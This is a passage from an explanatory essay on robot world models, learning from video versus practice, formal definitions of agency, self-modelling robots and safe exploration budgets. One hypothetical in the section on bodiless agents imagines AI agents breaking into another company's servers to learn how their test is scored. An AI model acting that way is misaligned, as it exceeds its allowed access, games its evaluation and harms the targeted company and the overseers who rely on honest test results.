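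The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the list for carrying too much information, so it can't contain a copy of the second frame and has to encode the most important changes. In first-person video, these are mostly the wearer's own movements, so a hand closing on a mug should get a similar latent action to a hand closing on a screwdriver.

Unlike an inverse dynamics model, this method needs no recordings with real commands to start. But a motor can't carry out a latent action, so to connect the model to a particular robot, Gao and colleagues replace the part that takes in actions and fine-tune the model on that robot's action-labelled data.

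They also tried the simpler approach of predicting frames without actions. The model learned some physical knowledge that carried over to unfamiliar objects, but it responded less well to a robot's commands, a weakness it shared with the frame predictor in the hall.

Actions inferred from video can include changes the person didn't cause. The training formula rewards encoding whatever changed, so a latent action could include a dog crossing the room along with the movement of the person's hand. Inferred actions also don't show why the person acted. If cooks lift the lid when they hear a pan about to boil over, a model trained on silent video may wrongly learn that lifting the lid causes the foam.

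*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) introduces a model called DreamZero, which predicts video and actions together. As Zhu explains, policies and predictors of various kinds can all be parts of one joint distribution. In this case it can be split as

$$p(o_{t+1}, a_t \mid h_t) = p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t)\; p(a_t \mid h_t, o_{t+1}).$$

The first factor is ordinary video prediction, which needs no commands, and the second is an inverse dynamics model. This helps explain why footage without commands can improve a robot's behaviour. Twelve minutes of video of people, or twenty minutes of video of other robots, improved DreamZero's performance on unfamiliar tasks by more than 42%. The gain is relative, so it would raise a 30% success rate to about 43%. A version trained on one robot also adapted to another with 30 minutes of play data, which usually means recordings of an operator handling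 objects without a set task.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) built an agent, Dreamer 4, that learned to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft without playing during training. The task takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, since the player has to gather wood, make tools and dig deep underground. A robot arm that reaches for a cup, by comparison, needs to plan only a few movements.

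Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, which included every key press and mouse movement. It first learned a world model from the recordings, then a policy that imitated the players. Finally, it improved the policy through reinforcement learning on sequences generated by the world model.

In 1,000 games of an hour each, the agent made an iron pickaxe, which a player needs to mine diamonds, 29% of the time and obtained diamonds 0.7% of the time. This shows that an agent can learn the task from recordings, but experienced players do far better. A policy that imitated the same players, starting from a language model that can process images, made the pickaxe in 11% of games. An older OpenAI agent, trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube videos with inferred actions, rarely got beyond making sticks.

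Practice in imagination had gone badly for Chen and colleagues' passive agents. Dreamer 4 probably had two advantages over them. Its recordings came from many players, who would have made many different mistakes. Its training also penalised the policy for straying from the imitation policy, one of the restraints the passive agents lacked.

An earlier version of Dreamer learned by playing Minecraft, without human data. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every agent trained this way found diamonds within 100 million steps. Finding a diamond at some point in a long training run is much easier than finding one in a given hour, so this result doesn't show that playing works better than learning from recorded video.

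Hafner and colleagues also directly measured how the amount of action data affects a world model's predictions. They trained models on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the player's actions for only some of those hours. They then gave each model the player's actions and tested how closely its predictions matched real footage. In the table, 0% is the score of a model trained with no actions and 100% is the score of one trained with all of them. The first measure compares images pixel by pixel, and the second compares local patterns.

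| Hours with actions | Pixel accuracy | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |

In another test, the model saw actions only from the game's ordinary landscape. It also saw unlabelled video of two unusual regions, one full of lava and the other of black towers. It still achieved 76% on the first measure and 80% on the second when predicting the effects of actions in those regions.

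So about 4% of the actions provided most of the benefit. But this benefit was in the quality of predicted images, and the agent that found diamonds had used all the actions. Minecraft is also an easy case, because the same key has much the same effect everywhere. A robot's push moves an empty pan much further than a full one, even though the two may look identical.

### Who chose what to film

Training on video is passive for the learner, but most of the footage comes from people moving on purpose. Someone filming a repair turns the camera towards the relevant screw and moves closer when a hand blocks the view. The people being filmed also choose informative actions, such as biting a strand of pasta to check whether it is done.

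V-JEPA 2's training set leaned heavily towards such material, with 134,000 hours of tutorials and many short clips of people handling objects. Its largest source was a general collection from YouTube, from which the researchers used a program to select scenes similar to those in four collections of human activity videos. This selection raised average accuracy by 1.4 points, but several of the tests came from the same four collections, so part of the gain came from training on scenes that resembled the tests.

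Gao and colleagues give a related reason for using video of everyday life. They argue that robot recordings are mostly expert demonstrations, and that a model trained only on experts' sensible actions learns too little about what other actions would do. Videos of daily life show people acting with more varied intentions.

The success of these models is therefore weak evidence that a machine could learn as much from fixed ceiling cameras. As in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, someone had to act to produce the data, but the actor didn't have to be the learner.

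### Hands in the right place, paper in the wrong one

In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether enough video of purposeful action could teach a model everything about how objects respond to hands. They trained video models on between 300 and 30,000 hours of recordings from head-mounted cameras. More than 14,000 people had made the recordings in homes, bakeries, farms and repair shops.

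The test used 150 clips by different people in different places. A model received the first frame and the person's movements, and predicted the next 1.6 seconds. The researchers outlined the hands and the handled objects in both the real and the predicted video and measured how much the outlines overlapped. This separates how well the model predicts where the body goes from how well it predicts what the body does to objects, which a general image-quality score would combine.

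Both scores improved with a hundred times more data, but the score for objects started lower and rose more slowly. In one example, the best model placed the hands almost exactly right, but the paper they were folding had the wrong shape throughout. Errors in tracking the outlines can't explain the gap, because even with those errors a flawless model would score about 0.93 for hands and 0.90 for objects.

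Adding more video was an inefficient way to improve predictions of the hands. When the researchers drew a stick figure of the person's arms and fingers onto the image grid, a model with 1,000 hours of training predicted the hands better than one with 30,000 hours and no stick figure. The stick figure improved predictions of the objects much less, and their score levelled off far below that of the hands.

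The recordings included the positions of the hands, arms and camera, so missing action labels can't explain this. Dong and colleagues suspect the training method. When a model is scored pixel by pixel, its score improves more from predicting a large, static kitchen correctly than from predicting a small piece of paper half hidden by fingers. When they changed the training to put more weight on the movement of handled objects, the object score levelled off at a higher value, though a large gap remained.

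Another possible cause is that video doesn't show force. A hand pulling gently on a sheet of paper can look the same as one about to tear it. A robot with touch sensors would record the difference, whether it moved itself or an operator drove it. No robot in the experiment learned from its own trials, so the results don't show whether such trials would close the gap.

### Ranking world models by what they help an agent do

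Beautiful video doesn't guarantee that a world model is useful for choosing actions, and small errors about paper might not make it useless. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks world models by how much they help a simulated agent succeed. The agent proposes several plans, the world model generates a video of each, and the agent picks the plan whose video looks best for the task. It carries out part of that plan, looks again and repeats.

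The table shows results for agents whose plans came from a model that processes both images and language. The right-hand column gives the best result with any world model tested, so it slightly overstates how well world models perform.

| Task | No world model | Best world model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Find where a photograph was taken | 35.4% | 46.5% |
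| Answer questions about a house (score) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Manipulate objects with an arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

World models helped most when the agent only had to predict how its view would change. In manipulation, the gain was two percentage points, or four of the 200 test episodes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gain to the difficulty of predicting contact between objects, which agrees with Dong and colleagues' findings. A weaker manipulation policy improved much more with a world model, from 24.0% to 44.7%, but this only brought it level with the better policy alone.

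Image quality was a poor guide to success. It mattered more whether the video showed the movement that the agent had proposed. Many video generators take instructions in words, and a phrase such as "turn left" doesn't specify how far to turn. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several generators on simulated recordings with exact actions, and success generally rose. On the recognition task, a fine-tuned generator with 1.5 billion parameters scored 61.0%, while a much larger one without this training scored 59.5%. The two tied on the task of finding the photograph's location.

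One exception was Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that scored best on recognition even though it had no such fine-tuning and took its instructions in words. A good enough video model may therefore make up for coarse control on a task that mostly requires looking.

None of the action data in this benchmark came from the agents' own choices, but the agents did act during the test and correct their plans as they went. Letting them simulate more possible futures also helped. One model's success rate on the recognition task rose from 53.4% to 61.0% when the average number of simulations per episode increased from 3 to 11.

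### Are teleoperated robots passive kittens?

The results so far are relevant to Hoffmann and Patni's comparison of a teleoperated robot to the kitten in the gondola. They argue more broadly that robotics has copied a method that suited other fields. Language and image models succeeded because researchers had huge datasets and the tasks, such as predicting the next word or labelling a picture, suited passive learning. Acting in the world, they argue, requires constantly adjusting movement to sensation.

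They add that such robots make little use of their bodies. A typical system reduces the robot to a standard camera and a gripper that opens and closes, so it can't take advantage of a springy finger or a specially shaped eye. V-JEPA 2's seven numbers fit this description well.

Hoffmann and Patni were discussing work from 2022 to 2024, and newer results count against the strongest version of their criticism. Like the passive kittens, which could not control their own movement, V-JEPA 2 had no control over its training data, yet it picked up cups in laboratories it had never seen. This is probably largely because a robot's recordings can include the motor commands, a difference Hoffmann and Patni concede. Gao and colleagues' comparison of video prediction with and without inferred actions also supports this explanation.

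The evidence above doesn't refute their more careful claim that a robot without trials of its own will learn inefficiently. RoboJEPA's largest model had 6,692 hours of action-labelled data and still failed nearly three-quarters of its pick-and-place trials. To settle the question, researchers would have to train one robot on teleoperated recordings and an identical robot on the same number of hours of its own practice.

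### Robots that practise

Experiments on real robots come closest to such a comparison when they start with demonstrations and then add practice. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, with tasks such as inserting a memory card into a computer's circuit board and flipping an object in a pan. Each robot began with a few demonstrations. As it practised, a person watched and took over when it went wrong, and the learning program stored these corrections along with the robot's own attempts.

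After one to two and a half hours of practice, the robots succeeded nearly every time. On average, they succeeded twice as often as policies trained by imitation and finished 1.8 times as fast. A policy trained by imitation learns the operator's pace, including any hesitation, whereas a higher reward for finishing sooner favors moving without hesitation.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, applied the idea to longer household and factory tasks in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). "VLA" stands for vision-language-action model, a policy that takes in images and written instructions. The company's method has three steps:

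1. The robot attempts the task, and people sometimes step in to correct it. They also record whether each attempt succeeded.
2. A second network learns from these attempts to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. If it expects 60 more seconds before a movement and only 40 just afterwards, the movement was better than average.
3. The policy trains on good and bad movements alike, each with a label that says which it was. In use, it receives a request for good ones.

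The robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

These gains came partly from people, who corrected the robots and judged the results. As in DAgger, each correction is an expert's answer to a situation that the robot got itself into. Training a policy on the corrections without the robot's other attempts would show how much each contributes. But the robot had to act and make mistakes before anyone could correct it, so this kind of data is hard to get from an operator who controls the robot well.

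The robots practiced for only an hour or two, compared with thousands of hours of recordings in the video studies. That practice made a robot reliable at one task in one setting, while the recordings gave V-JEPA 2 modest success with several tasks in rooms it had never been in. In simulation, Chen and colleagues found that self-generated data equal to a tenth of the recording typically closed the gap with an active learner. The robot results are compatible with a similar division, in which recordings supply most of the knowledge and practice corrects the policy's mistakes.

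### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, expect the balance to shift much further towards practice. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that learning from human data is reaching a limit, because AI developers have used up most of the best data or soon will, and because imitation can't lead to discoveries that no human has made. They think learning from experience has no such limit, because an agent produces better data as it improves.

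AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people. It then generated a hundred million more through trial and error with a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the consequences of actions. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but someone who eats the cake provides better evidence. A learner that relies on the expert's reading will never find a good recipe that the expert wrongly dismisses.

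The argument that recordings limit what a robot can learn is strongest for imitation. A policy that copies operators is unlikely to surpass them, and Luo and colleagues' faster robots are a small example of what practice can add. The argument applies less to world models, because a model that has learned how objects respond can support plans that nobody in the recordings carried out. Dreamer 4 improved on its imitation policy this way without any new experience. But if the recordings never show what happens when a robot grips a wet glass too hard, planning can't supply the answer, and somebody has to run the trial.

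How soon robots could learn mainly from their own trials depends on how much time and labor each trial takes. AlphaProof's trials ran on computers, and a program checked every result. A robot that made one attempt a minute, day and night, would need about 190 years to make a hundred million attempts. A thousand robots could do it in about ten weeks, provided that someone put the objects back after each attempt.

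## Whether movement gives an agent agency

A robot that practises folding laundry gets better at it, but practice does not obviously make it more of an agent, since it was already one under the broad definition used so far. The claim that movement produces agency is interesting only under a stricter definition, and researchers have proposed several.

"Agency" can mean control over outcomes, so that a robot that can open doors has more of it than one that can't. It can also mean pursuing goals, or telling the effects of one's own actions from other events, as when people realise that the lift was already coming before they pressed the button. A system may have one of these without the others. A crane, for example, has a lot of control over outcomes but no goal of its own. Some definitions are stricter. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves the word for systems that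 deliberate with a model of the world, but accepts that other fields may need other definitions.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of control that doesn't require a goal. They treat an agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by acting and receives it through its sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest amount of information that an action can carry into a later observation:

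$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A_t; S_{t+1}).$$

Empowerment is the maximum of $I(A_t; S_{t+1})$ over all possible ways of choosing actions, where $A_t$ is the action, $S_{t+1}$ is the next sensor reading, and $I$ is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It therefore depends on what the agent could do, not on what its policy actually does.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, show that if chance plays no part, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. Suppose a robot on a grid senses its own position and can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. The table compares this robot with two cameras.

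| Situation | Possible next observations | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in the open | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Robot in a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Camera that can pan to 5 different views | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Fixed camera | 1 | 0 bits |

The robot in the corner still has five commands, but two of them push it against a wall and have the same result as staying put. With two moves, it can reach 6 cells from the corner and 13 from the open floor, which gives 2.58 and 3.70 bits.

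Movement alone doesn't produce empowerment. If the floor is so slippery that the robot ends up in one of the five cells at random, whatever its command, its empowerment is zero even though it moves constantly.

The panning camera has as much empowerment as the robot in the open, even though it controls only which part of the room it sees and can't change anything in the room. This is because Klyubin and colleagues deliberately define empowerment to count only the effects that an agent can perceive. They imagine a neurosurgeon who notices that a person can make a particular neuron fire. If that person never perceives the result, even indirectly, the neuron adds nothing to their empowerment. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a robot can push a box but its sensors can't detect where the box is.

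Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing which parts of the future count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice in its formula. If only the positions of the furniture count, the panning camera scores zero, while a robot that can push chairs scores above zero. A score in bits therefore means little without a statement of what the agent is supposed to control.

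Empowerment also can't show that learning by moving makes a robot more of an agent. Two identical robots on the same spot have the same empowerment, even if one was trained through its own trials and the other on video, because they have the same wheels and the same floor. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the body and its surroundings, not a score for the controller. Training affects how well an agent uses the control available to it. In the tandem experiments, both Atari networks had the same joystick, but the one that had played during training scored much higher.

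Rewarding an agent for empowerment doesn't make it move around either. In Mantiuk and colleagues' grid world of ice and lava, the simpler agent never left its starting place when empowerment was its only reward, because it was safe and had options there.

An agent presumably has to be open to influence as well as able to exert it. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call this openness plasticity and measure it by how much information an agent's observations carry into its later actions. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment when the environment is treated as the one acting. They also speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. A music box would not qualify because nothing it senses changes the tune, nor would a microphone with no output, because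 it can't affect anything. Neither condition requires a body, so a program that exchanges text with a user could meet both.

### Would it act differently in a different world?

An agent can have many options without having a goal. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) test for goals by asking whether a system would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They want such a test partly because a system that competently pursues a goal may also try to acquire resources.

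In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

and if it goes left, with probability 0.3. An experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. If the mouse switches to going left, this is evidence that it had been going right in order to get cheese. A rock that happens to block a pipe reduces the flow of water perfectly, but it won't adapt if someone fits a wider pipe.

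A thermostat fails this test because, if an engineer replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent.

They similarly conclude that most policies trained by reinforcement learning are not agents, although the training process is. Engineers usually freeze a policy's parameters after training, so if somebody swaps the cables to a robot's left and right wheels, the policy may go on steering into walls. The training process would find a new policy if it ran again. This conclusion holds even for a very capable policy, because the theorem of Richens and colleagues shows that such a policy encodes the effects of its actions, but doesn't show that it would detect a change in those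 effects.

By Kenton and colleagues' test, learning by acting can make a training process an agent when learning from a fixed recording would not. A training process that uses the robot's own trials will adapt to the swapped cables, since the new trials will go differently. One that uses old recordings will produce the same policy as before until somebody makes new recordings.

But a policy can itself pass the test without having learned by acting. The agents in Lampinen and colleagues' study learned only by imitating recordings, yet they would have chosen a different final action if they had found different causes in their own experiments.

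The test requires researchers to say which variables in a causal model represent mechanisms, such as the slipperiness of the ice. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the same model can be written with or without such variables, and that the test finds an agent in only one version. It adds that the test is theoretical and that researchers cannot apply it in practice. Watching a system's behavior alone is hardly an alternative. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that systems that behave alike can have very different internal mechanisms.

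### Agency and the frame of reference

Perhaps no test of agency can avoid such choices. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a common account: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to those goals. They argue that each condition depends on a decision by whoever is judging.

Whether a teleoperated robot has agency depends on where an observer draws the system's boundary. If the boundary includes only the robot, its commands come from outside and it is hardly the source of its actions. If the boundary also includes the operator and the joystick, the whole system acts for itself and pursues goals. Whether a system has goals also depends on how an observer describes it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues note that one could describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees as having the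 goal of doing so. To dismiss this description as empty, an observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Judging whether a system adapts raises the same difficulty, because a frozen policy changes its action whenever its input changes but always responds to the same input in the same way.

In the formal scheme of *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which its internal state influences the world, although that influence exists only in the interpretation.

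Some people reject the idea that observers should draw the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) reports their objection that if a system needs an external agent to separate it from its surroundings, then that agent needs something else to separate it from its own, and so on forever. They conclude that a real agent must define its own boundary, as a living cell does with its membrane.

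The regress is a good objection to the idea that observers create agency, but a weaker one to the idea that measuring agency requires a frame. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet police can still enforce speed limits. Similarly, researchers who agree on a boundary and a goal can compare the agency of two robots. Abel, Barreto and colleagues offer a philosophical argument rather than a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a good frame.

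### Telling one's own effects from other events

When a robot turns its camera ten degrees to the left, it should see the whole room shift ten degrees to the right. If one chair shifts fourteen degrees, the camera's turn doesn't explain the extra four, and a person may have moved the chair. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed that the brain makes this comparison between predicted and actual movement, which psychologists call the comparator model. In a robot, the world model can predict the shift, and the robot attributes any large difference to something other than its own movement.

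The method produces both false alarms and misses. A wheel that slips on a rug produces a remainder even though nothing outside the robot has moved. If a person pushes the robot exactly where it was about to go, the remainder is zero and the method misses the push.

Kahl, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self*, built such comparisons into a simulated agent. One layer of their model handles movement and another strategy. Each layer adjusts how much weight it gives to its expectations and to new evidence, based on how accurate its predictions were. The researchers call the result a "sense of control". They illustrate its use with an inline skater who keeps going over slightly rough ground but switches to walking once control becomes unreliable.

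For this ability, the robot needs to know which commands went to its motors, but it doesn't need to have chosen them. It could learn to make the predictions from teleoperated recordings. If an operator were driving it, it would still classify the resulting motion as its own, because the commands and the view would match. The robot can therefore use the comparison to detect that its motors caused a change, but not to identify who decided to run them.

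### Robots that work out their own bodies

A robot needs a model of its own body to predict the results of its commands, and that model becomes wrong if the body breaks. In 2006, Josh Bongard and colleagues at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that could work out its own shape. It had eight motors and two tilt sensors but no description of how its parts fitted together.

The robot made a random movement, and its program generated 15 candidate models of a body that could have produced the sensor readings. The program then searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, and the robot performed it. After 16 movements, the robot used the best model to work out a way to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model by the same process and learned to limp.

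The team also ran versions that made 16 random movements, using about the same amount of computation. The version that chose its movements was more likely to find the right arrangement of limbs. All the versions moved themselves, so the advantage came from choosing informative movements, as it did for Plan2Explore.

Later researchers have kept the idea but often use cameras and learned models. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts self-modelling with methods that search for a workable policy without first working out how the body has changed. Those methods often rely on the assumption that the damaged robot still resembles a simulation of the intact one. Self-modelling can handle much larger changes, but it needs more data.

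A robot that shares a room with others has to distinguish its own body from theirs to model itself. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid with 29 joints to make this distinction. A fixed camera across the room filmed it with either a person or, in simulation, an identical robot. The learning program received the robot's joint angles and the outline of each body in the picture, but no label identifying the robot's outline.

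The program learned by taking the robot's joint angles at one instant and picking the picture taken at that instant from among pictures taken at other times. The other body's pose gives no information about the robot's joints, so the program could succeed only by finding the outline that matched the joint angles. The table shows how often it then chose the right body in new pictures. With two bodies, guessing would be right half the time.

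| System | Robot and person | Two identical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Gao and colleagues' program | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Same program, giving both outlines equal weight | 75.1% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.1% | 61.7% |

The last two rows are for general-purpose models that had no training on this robot, whereas the program learned from thousands of pictures of it. The comparison shows that the general models couldn't match a list of joint angles to a body without practice, but it doesn't rule out that they could learn to.

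Once its own outline had been identified, the robot learned which points in space its body would fill for any set of joint angles. The overlap between the predicted and true body was 0.90 out of 1, the same as with perfectly labelled outlines. The overlap fell to 0.77 when the researchers deliberately mislabelled a fifth of the outlines, and to 0.11 when they mislabelled half. The robot then used what it had learned to reach for a small night-light on a table. Its hand came within ten centimetres, close enough to switch the light on, in 44 of 50 attempts. When the light was behind a board with a round hole, the arm reached it through the hole in 10 of 14 settings.

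Visual self-modelling can be fragile outside the laboratory. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra, 2025) found that blurred or noisy images and cluttered backgrounds significantly degraded existing methods. Cleaning up the images and separating the robot from the background restored performance to near normal.

The humanoid's program learned from joint angles rather than commands, so the angles and pictures would have matched just as well if a person had bent the robot's arms by hand. The robot has learned which body is its own, which is different from learning which events it caused. Kahl and colleagues likewise separate a sense of owning a body from a sense of agency. Babies also seem to learn this matching months before most of them crawl. Chen, Gao and colleagues cite studies in which infants of three to five months detected the match between the felt and seen movements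 of their own limbs.

### Why this is not evidence of felt agency

Words such as "self" and "sense of control" suggest that these robots feel something when they act. Defense One's *Building An Unkillable Robot* (2015) reports that one scientist called the limping robot's behaviour a form of consciousness. It also quotes Bongard, who said it was still an open question whether humans or animals are conscious in a similar way, thinking in terms of a self-image and rehearsing actions before trying them.

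The experiments measured how often a program picked the right outline and how close a hand came to a lamp. A robot with no subjective experience could achieve the same scores, because predictions, subtraction and a search for the best fit are enough to explain its success. A speakerphone similarly predicts how the sound from its own loudspeaker will return through the microphone and subtracts it, so that callers don't hear their own voices. It can tell its own effects from other sounds, but nobody supposes that it feels responsible for them.

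In people, such comparisons may well contribute to the feeling of being in control. Researchers have used the comparator model to explain delusions in which patients believe that someone else is controlling their movements. But a process that contributes to a feeling in a human brain need not produce one elsewhere. Kahl and colleagues say that their model isn't meant to express subjective experience. The robots therefore provide evidence about a practical skill, but not about whether they feel in control.

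### Did living agency begin with movement?

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued influentially that movement, perception and desire belong together, and that the gap between need and satisfaction gives an animal an aim. A plant's roots already touch its food, but an animal has to perceive food at a distance, move towards it, and keep wanting it throughout the journey.

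Later work applies similar ideas to much simpler organisms. *Transforming Agency* (2024) sets three requirements for agency. The system must produce and maintain itself as an individual. This must give it norms, meaning that some conditions keep it going and others destroy it. It must also regulate its exchanges with its surroundings according to those norms. The standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium has no nervous system, but sugar is good for it because it helps keep the bacterium going. Nothing is good for a thermostat in this sense, because a thermostat doesn't produce and maintain itself.

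The bacterium's swimming is only one way to meet the last condition. A plant that closes its leaf pores during a drought also regulates its exchanges with its surroundings to survive, without going anywhere. On this account, self-maintenance, not movement, gave organisms something to act for, though movement greatly extended what they could do for themselves. Jonas also traced the origin of concern to metabolism, the constant exchange of matter that an organism must maintain to exist.

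Jonas's view therefore doesn't support the claim that the ability to move makes a machine an agent. He argued that target-seeking torpedoes have no purposes of their own, even though they have sensors, move themselves and correct their course, because nothing is at stake for them. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger is a little more like an animal, but if its battery runs out, it only stops until someone recharges it. These are philosophical arguments about what counts as a purpose, and no experiment has shown that a system needs a metabolism to pursue a goal.

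### Agents without bodies

Software is the most direct evidence that an agent can have agency without a moving body. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes the agency of programs built on language models along three dimensions: how rigid their preferences are, how independently they operate and how long they persist with a goal. A program can score high on all three without being able to move physically.

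A language model can also have physical effects. *Transforming Agency* notes that although such a model can't pick up an umbrella, it can tell a person to take one or send a signal that closes a car's window.

Suppose a company is testing a group of AI agents, and some of them break into another company's servers to find out how the test is scored.

These agents have no bodies, but they affect the other company's systems, and the simplest way to describe what they do is in terms of a goal. They would therefore count as agents under the definitions based on control and on the pursuit of goals. The break-in wouldn't show that they felt anything or knew which events they had caused.

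Someone who thinks agency needs movement could reply that software agents do move in a sense, because they act on a system, see what changes and act again. That is true, and it fits the idea of softbots in UNIX. But if every such exchange counts as movement, the claim that agency needs movement means only that an agent must be able to act, which is already part of the definition of an agent.

The other reply, in Jonas's spirit, is that the software gets its goals from training and instructions rather than having its own, and loses nothing if it fails. This may matter a great deal for whether such a system has interests that people should respect, but much less to a company whose servers are under attack.

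## Hazards of learning by trial in the physical world

A robot's failures can cause its owner large losses even if the robot itself loses nothing. A game-playing program can start again after a bad game, but restarting a robot doesn't repair a glass it has dropped. A robot also learns very little from a trial whose outcome it can already predict, so the most informative trials are often ones that may well go wrong.

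Suppose a robot has to find out how hard it can squeeze a certain kind of wine glass. The glasses are identical, and the weakest squeeze that breaks one is equally likely to be any whole number of newtons from 1 to 16. The quickest method is to start at 8 newtons and halve the remaining range each time, which takes four squeezes. Each squeeze provides 1 bit of information but has an even chance of breaking a glass, so the robot breaks two on average. If it starts at 1 newton and goes up by 1 each time, it breaks at most one glass but needs about eight squeezes on average, and the first provides only a third of a bit. A robot with a single glass should not look for the breaking point, and can stop squeezing once its grip holds.

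### A million trial actions

Small risks add up quickly for a machine that learns by trial. If each exploratory action has a one-in-10,000 chance of damaging something, a million actions will cause

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 100$$

breakages on average. At ten actions a second, a million actions take about 28 hours, so something breaks roughly every 17 minutes. At the same rate, the 3.5 million steps that Plan2Explore took in simulation would have caused 350 breakages.

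If engineers made each action a hundred times safer, the robot would still have a 63% chance of breaking something in a million actions. To be 95% confident from trials alone that the risk per action was below one in a million, engineers would need the robot to complete about three million actions without damage, or 83 hours of movement.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed "safe exploration" among five practical research problems about accidents. Researchers later built shared tests for it. In Safety Gym, which *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes, simulated robots called Point, Car and Doggo have to reach a goal on a flat surface without entering unsafe areas. A later set of tasks, Safety Gymnasium, also counts safety violations, which according to *SB-TRPO* (2025) are touching or displacing a hazard, leaving a safe region or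 going too fast.

### A budget for damage

The usual way to formalise safe learning is to keep damage separate from reward. At each step $t$ the agent receives a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$, and it has a budget $d$ for the total cost. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, state the problem as

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

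where $\gamma$ again discounts later steps. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. With a single score, a robot could make up for a broken vase by working faster, but here no amount of reward can buy a larger budget. For exploration to be safe, every policy that the robot tries during learning has to stay within the budget, as well as the one it ends up with.

The limit applies to an average, however, so a policy can meet it and still cause a rare disaster. Suppose the limit is an average of 1 per run, bumping into a chair counts as 1 and falling down the stairs counts as 1,000. One policy bumps into a chair in every run. Another never touches a chair but falls down the stairs in one run out of a thousand. Without discounting, both average exactly 1 per run, so both meet the limit.

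The falls are also easy to miss. Wendl and colleagues usually estimate average costs from 128 runs, and a batch of that size would contain no fall 88% of the time. Setting the cost of a fall at a million would permit only one fall in a million runs, but nobody could check that rate on a real robot. Discounting also reduces the weight of later falls. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a fall at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a fall at the start.

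A stricter rule would limit the probability of ever entering certain states, such as the stairwell. Wendl and colleagues leave high-probability limits on particular states to future work.

### Breaking things in simulation first

A simulated robot can fall down stairs repeatedly without damage. But a simulator never matches the real world exactly, so engineers often train a policy on many versions of it with different friction, weights and delays, a method called domain randomisation.

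As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, tested this on a fast remote-controlled car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation kept within the cost limit in simulation and greatly exceeded it on both real machines. The researchers' own method, SPiDR, adds a penalty to the cost of each action:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a),$$

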